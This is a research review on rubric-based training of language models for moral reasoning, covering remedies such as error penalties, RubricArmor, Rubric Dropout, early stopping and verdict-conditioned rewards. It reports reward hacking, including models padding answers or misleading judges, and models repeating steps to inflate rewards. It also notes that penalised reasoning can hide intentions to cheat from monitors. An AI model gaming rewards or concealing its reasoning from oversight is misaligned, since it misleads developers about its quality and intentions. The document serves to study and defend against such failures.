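Someone might object that if nobody knows the right verdict in a hard case, nobody can say that training made the verdicts worse, only that it changed them.

One reply is that people still agree about easier cases, such as the patient left to die so that a colleague can sleep. If training makes a model more likely to approve of that, the model has got worse by a standard that people on both sides of most moral disputes accept. But agreement isn't proof, since experts in the past agreed on some terrible things. Popular opinion is an even weaker standard, as Kilov and colleagues' comparison with common mistakes in arithmetic suggests. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* reports that updates did not always bring models closer to human judgements about self-driving cars, but this doesn't show that those models got worse.

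Consistency can be checked without consensus on which moral judgements are right. Suppose a model lets the same deer live in one version and die in the other. If one outcome is better, one of the two verdicts is wrong, even if nobody knows which. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in about 47 per cent of the pairs, so on this reasoning nearly a quarter of its individual verdicts were wrong. A higher contradiction rate after training would be a bad sign under almost any moral theory.

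The main exception is a theory that distinguishes causing a death from allowing one. Its supporters could reasonably refuse to order the killing and also refuse to prevent it. The bias towards answering "no" is harder to defend when the question asks which of two options is better. If it only asks whether an option is wrong, someone who thinks both are acceptable can consistently answer "no" twice.

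Researchers can also test which verdicts people endorse on reflection. They could show people the model's verdicts from before and after training, with the strongest arguments for each, and ask which they accept, both then and a week later. A verdict that people still accept after hearing the other side is better evidence of improvement than one they prefer on first reading. Landes and colleagues make a related distinction between being convinced by a model's reasons and deferring to the model. Thoughtful people may still disagree after a week, however. A persuasive model could also influence their reflection, so humans should write some of the arguments.

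Moral competence, unlike moral performance, depends on a model's reasons, and this distinction helps here too. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors argue in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026) that tests should cover competence as well as performance. UAB, one co-author's university, quotes their claim that evidence of competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". On this view, a model can get worse even if none of its verdicts becomes indefensible. It would be less competent, for example, if its advice to the doctor came to depend more on the smell of the waiting room and less on what the patient wants, regardless of which advice is right.

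Haas and colleagues also treat moral pluralism as a challenge for testing any model that people use around the world, and pluralism limits what a before-and-after study can conclude. Suppose training changed a model's advice in disputed cases about family secrets from an even split to 90 per cent in favour of disclosure, with no loss of consistency and no change on cases where people agree. The developer could not tell from these measures whether the change was an improvement, but could still publish it so that families who disagree with the change would know what the model is likely to tell them.

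## What reduces the effect, and what does each remedy cost?

If training raises a model's component score without improving its verdicts, the developer can change the rubric, weaken the optimisation, make points for argument depend on the verdict, or stop training on the score. Researchers have tested versions of most of these remedies in medicine, science, mathematics or general chat, but hardly at all in moral reasoning. The hidden-diagnosis case roughly illustrates how each would work in moral reasoning. In that case, Answer A makes a full case for concealing the diagnosis and scores 13/13, while Answer B makes a shorter case for telling the patient and scores 10/13.

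### More penalties for errors

Rubrics in medicine and ethics put only about a tenth of their weight on avoiding errors, so the simplest repair is to add penalties. Suppose the expert adds a criterion worth −3 for letting the family's distress outweigh a competent patient's claim to know, which raises the total absolute weight to 16. A makes this error and gets none of the new points, while B avoids it and gets all three, so both score 13/16. A penalty of 4 would put B ahead. The reversed version of A, which makes the same full case but gives the patient's claim more weight, would beat both.

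This penalty is more neutral than a criterion that names the correct verdict, because an answer could still recommend concealment for another reason, such as that the patient had asked not to know. But the expert has to foresee each kind of bad weighing. Another answer might put the hospital's convenience first, or treat the patient's age as a reason to keep quiet, and each would need its own penalty. Merits are easier to list because a writer can find most of them in one good answer, while faults are spread across all the bad answers a model might give. Yang and colleagues, whose *Rubric Dropout* leaves the rubric as written, mention this extra work as a drawback of negative criteria.

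Some faults occur in every kind of case, so a developer can write one penalty and reuse it. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), He, Li and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions and included criteria against tricks that fool the judge. Without these criteria, the model tended to write overlong answers or insert odd material that misled the judge into giving high scores. They base this on reading the outputs and give no counts. A moral rubric could similarly penalise considerations that play no part in the conclusion. That would discourage padding, but it would not affect A, which uses everything it mentions.

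*AdvancedIF* also tested a stricter way of combining scores on the criteria. A model rewarded only for meeting every criterion averaged 58.1 on the benchmark, compared with 53.6 for one rewarded for the fraction it met. (The paper gives 55.7 for a mixture of the two, but the three scores behind that figure average 52.8.) An all-or-nothing reward stops an answer from making up for a serious fault with many small merits. It suits instruction-following, where a user usually wants every instruction followed, but not moral rubrics. If an answer had an independent 70 per cent chance of meeting each of 20 criteria, it would meet them all about once in 1,250 attempts. The model would almost never be rewarded, even for good answers that reasonably left something out. A developer could apply the strict rule only to the most serious errors, but would still have to list them.

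### Changing the rubric as the model changes

A fixed rubric can't penalise a trick that its author didn't think of. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria during training by comparing the trained model's answers with a reference model's and turning the differences into new criteria. This improved results by up to 8 per cent over training on fixed rubrics, across tests that included GPQA, which has an answer key. Prominent themes in the new criteria were transparency, practicality, organisation and reasoning.

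The drawback is that the standard changes while the model is learning. Shan and Shao warn that updating rubrics and models together can create feedback loops and make the criteria drift. If the comparisons slightly favour compromises, for example, the new criteria will reward them, the model will propose more of them, and later comparisons may add more criteria of this kind. In mathematics, an answer key would expose the drift, but ethics has no answer key, so the drift could be mistaken for progress.

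Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, instead look for weaknesses before training starts. Their method, RubricArmor, uses several language-model agents:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task.
2. The judge confirms that the answer gets full marks.
3. A separate quality judge, which does not see the criteria, confirms that the answer has a serious defect.
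4. A repair agent revises the rubric.
5. The judge checks that the bad answer now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria survive.

The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks until the repair adds a check on the city's location.

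The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, with one answer in each pair known to be better. The repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for the unrepaired ones and 74.0 per cent for the best rival method. Accuracy was only 71.7 per cent when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing out bad answers. The repairs mostly improved existing criteria instead of adding more. On one group of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66.

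They also trained three small models on the rubrics, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. In one of the two exceptions, a rival method had a slightly higher raw win rate for a seven-billion-parameter model (39.99 against 39.64 per cent), but RubricArmor led by 33.64 to 31.89 after a correction for length. This suggests that the rival's advantage came from longer answers. GPT-4.1 judged all of these results, so they don't show that people would prefer the answers.

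RubricArmor requires many model calls for every rubric, and any mistake by the quality judge can end up in the criteria. Such mistakes are a more serious problem in ethics. Answer A is exactly the kind of attack the method looks for, but it would lead to a repair only if the judge rated advising concealment as a serious failure. The judge is instructed not to reject valid alternatives, so in a disputed case it must either let A pass or write its own moral view into the rubric. The method should work better for faults that nearly everyone recognises, such as leaving the sick climber behind. The RubricArmor paper did not test the method on moral dilemmas.

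*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) compares candidate rubrics using synthetic pairs of answers and has a similar limitation. Its comparison model may misjudge answers whose quality it can't verify. The paper gives complex code as an example, and a verdict on a hard moral case is at least as difficult to verify.

### Scoring a random part of the rubric

Rubric Dropout keeps the rubric as written but removes a random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step. Yang and colleagues write the reward as:

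R(x, y; m) = Σₖ mₖwₖsₖ / Σₖ mₖwₖ

Here wₖ and sₖ are each criterion's weight and mark, as in an ordinary rubric score. The new term, mₖ, is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if it doesn't. At least three criteria always count. All 16 answers to a question are marked on the same criteria because GRPO compares their scores with one another.

Randomly leaving out criteria at each training step is meant to make narrow tricks less reliable. Suppose two answers each beat a rival by 4 points, one by meeting a single criterion worth 4 and the other by meeting four criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50 per cent chance of being left out, both leads shrink to 2 points on average, but the first disappears in half of the steps and the second in one step in 16. Training should therefore favour broad improvements over single tricks. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and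 don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

The table compares dropout with the ordinary training runs described earlier for the largest model (eight billion parameters). GPT-4o-mini was again the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the stronger judge.

| | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, about half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, about half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
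| Stronger judge's highest score | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Stronger judge's average score, steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Criteria credited by the training judge but not the stronger one | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline without preventing it. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. In medicine, removing too many criteria (about 60 per cent) left the late score half a point below that of ordinary training.

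The smaller gains may be due to chance, because nearly every setting had only one training run. The exception was the four-billion-parameter model in medicine, which the researchers trained twice with about half the criteria dropped. Ordinary training gave a late score of 23.2, while the two runs gave 26.2 and 23.1, a gain of three points in one and none in the other. The seven-point gain in science is less likely to be due to chance.

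Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because when one is dropped the other may still reward the same trick. With two duplicates and a dropout rate of 50 per cent, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the largest gain came from the setting with repeated runs, and ordinary dropout did better in the earlier pair of runs there.

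Dropping criteria at random adds almost no work, since the judge marks every criterion anyway, but it can't supply a criterion that is missing. On the original rubric, A and B differ only in that A cites the consent rule and names the family's interest. If three of the six criteria are dropped at random, at least one of these two remains 80 per cent of the time, and A wins. The other 20 per cent of the time the answers tie, so B never wins.

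### Stopping early and limiting drift

Yang and colleagues' results also support early stopping. In science, ordinary training peaked at 67.5, while training with dropout averaged 57.4 late in the run. A developer who could find the peak would do better to stop there than to continue training with dropout. The peak slightly overstates performance because it is the highest of many noisy measurements, but that can't explain a ten-point gap.

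The peak is hard to find. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much as the training judge, so developers can afford it only for occasional checks. The self-internalization gap costs less to measure, but it tracks progress towards satisfying the rubric. In ethics, the developer would want to stop when verdicts on agreed cases begin to get worse, and detecting that requires hundreds of such cases. Stopping early also means the model misses whatever it would still have learned. If A-like answers score higher from the start, verdicts may decline from the first step, and it would be best not to do this training at all.

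Developers can also limit how far the model moves. The usual objective, which Shan and Shao set out, is to maximise:

average score − β × KL divergence from the starting model

A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. If training reached the best possible trade-off, it would multiply each answer's original probability by e^(score/β) and then rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give A, which scores 1.00, or B, which scores 0.77. After training, it would give A 56 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 91 per cent of the time with β = 0.1. No positive value of β would make B more likely than A.

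A large β also holds back good changes, but a small one does little to limit the final result. The RubricArmor experiments used a β of 0.001. With that value, the model in this example would eventually give A almost every time. Training usually ends long before that, so the length of training matters more than the penalty.

### Making points for argument depend on the verdict

The remedies so far mostly leave the verdict out of the reward. Conditional reward modelling, a method from mathematics, ties the credit for each step to the final answer. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a scorer to estimate h, the probability that a step puts the solution beyond rescue, given that all the earlier steps were sound. The step's reward is log(1 − h), and the probability that the whole solution succeeds is:

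S = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

For three steps with h values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, S is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. The rewards are −0.11, −0.22 and −0.69, which add up to the logarithm of 0.36. No reward can be above zero, so a model can't raise its total by adding steps.

The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on these rewards alone. The model solved 77.8 per cent of the problems in MATH500, a standard test set, compared with 76.2 per cent for a model trained on answer checks. With two other step scorers, the model learned to earn high rewards by repeating itself, and its accuracy fell. Conditional reward modelling still depends on an answer key, because the scorer learned from solutions labelled as right or wrong.

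A simple moral version would multiply the component score by 1 if the verdict passes and by 0 if it fails. If the developer's label says that the doctor should tell the patient, the rewards are:

| Answer | Advice | Component score | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Conceal | 1.00 | Fails | 0 |
| B | Tell | 0.77 | Passes | 0.77 |
| A, reversed | Tell | 1.00 | Passes | 1.00 |

B now scores higher than A, and in a GRPO group with two answers of each kind, B's advantage changes from −1 to +1. An answer that fails on the verdict can't make up for it, however good its argument is. Among answers that give the right advice, the one with the fuller argument still scores higher.

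This remedy requires somebody to label the verdicts, and component scores were meant to avoid that work. The labels don't have to be perfect. If each label is right with probability q, B's average reward is 0.77q and A's is 1 − q, so B does better whenever q is above about 0.57. But this assumes the errors are random. If the labellers all share a mistaken view about families and secrets, the model will learn it.

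If the labellers disagree, the developer could take a side by passing only one verdict, or pass both. Passing both would make the multiplier 1 for every answer, leaving the component score as the whole reward. A developer could apply the rule only to agreed cases and hope that better weighing carries over to disputed ones, but there is little evidence that it would. An and Du come closest to testing this, but they added the rewards for verdicts and vocabulary instead of multiplying them.

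### Rewarding verdicts alone

A developer with trusted labels might prefer to drop the component score and reward only the verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong. The researchers trained language models as judges that compare two answers, give reasons and pick the better one. They rewarded some models only for agreeing with the human choice. For others, they multiplied that reward by a score for how well the model's reasons matched those of human experts.

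Rewarding the choice alone made the reasons worse. The match with the experts' reasons fell from 25 to 21 per cent, while the combined reward raised it to 37 per cent. After training on choices alone, 62 per cent of the reasons contained praise for one answer but no comparison with the other, up from 18 per cent before training. The combined reward also led to better choices. A model with 14 billion parameters averaged 82.9 per cent accuracy on two tests, compared with 76.8 per cent after training on choices alone.

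When the researchers also rewarded only the reasons, the models made choices that did not fit their reasoning. This mismatch after training is some of the closest evidence for the central worry about component scores. But the paper mentions the result only in a short note without any figures, and the task was judging answers, not moral dilemmas.

Multiplying the two rewards therefore protects both the reasons and the choice, but it requires human labels for both. It also shares a weakness with An and Du's reward, because only the argument points count once every answer in a group reaches the right verdict.

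### Keeping the score out of training

The most cautious option is to use component scores only for evaluation. If training doesn't reward citing the consent rule, an answer that cites it is more likely to do so because the rule matters to its argument. But a developer who trains ten models and releases the one with the highest component score is still optimising for that score, through best-of-n selection on whole models.

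The main drawback is losing the dense reward that rubrics provide. Verdict labels are a coarser substitute, and they become less useful as the model improves. If a model gives the right verdict on a case 98 per cent of the time and the developer samples 16 answers, there is about a 72 per cent chance that all 16 will be right, in which case the verdicts provide no training signal for GRPO. For disputed cases without labels, the developer would have to use holistic grades, which reward persuasive writing, or leave those cases out of training.

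A less drastic option is to score only the final answer and keep graders from seeing the model's private reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that readable reasoning is valuable for safety because monitors can detect cheating more easily when the model's reasoning states the intention to cheat. The same applies to moral advice. A model might write privately that the family is more likely to complain than the patient, and then recommend concealment. If a rubric penalised that sentence, training could remove it without changing the advice, and the developer would lose the best clue to what had gone wrong.

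Leaving thinking traces unscored conflicts with the proposal to use *MoReBench*'s rubrics to supervise them. The developer loses direct feedback on the reasoning, including its mistakes. Even if the traces are unscored, training on the final answer can still change them.

### Judge error and omitted weighing

Some remedies reduce the credit that a judge gives by mistake, while others can correct errors in weighing that the original rubric did not cover.

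| Remedy | Mistaken credit from the judge | Bad weighing missing from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge | Reduces it | No effect |
| Criteria against padding | Reduce some of it | No effect |
| Rubric Dropout | Reduces it somewhat | No effect |
| Early stopping or a drift penalty | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Penalties for particular weighings | No effect | Correct those the expert foresees |
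| Attack and repair before training | Reduces some of it, through clearer criteria | Corrects it where the quality judge is right |
| Argument points that depend on the verdict | Stops it from rescuing a failed verdict | Corrects it where trusted labels exist |
| No training on the score | Stops training from exploiting it | Stops training from reinforcing it |

The evidence is strongest for remedies that address judge error, partly because researchers can measure that error with a stronger judge. But in the hidden-diagnosis case the judge made no mistakes, and A still won. For B to win, someone has to decide that the family's distress does not outweigh the patient's claim, and then build that decision into a penalty, a repair or a verdict label.
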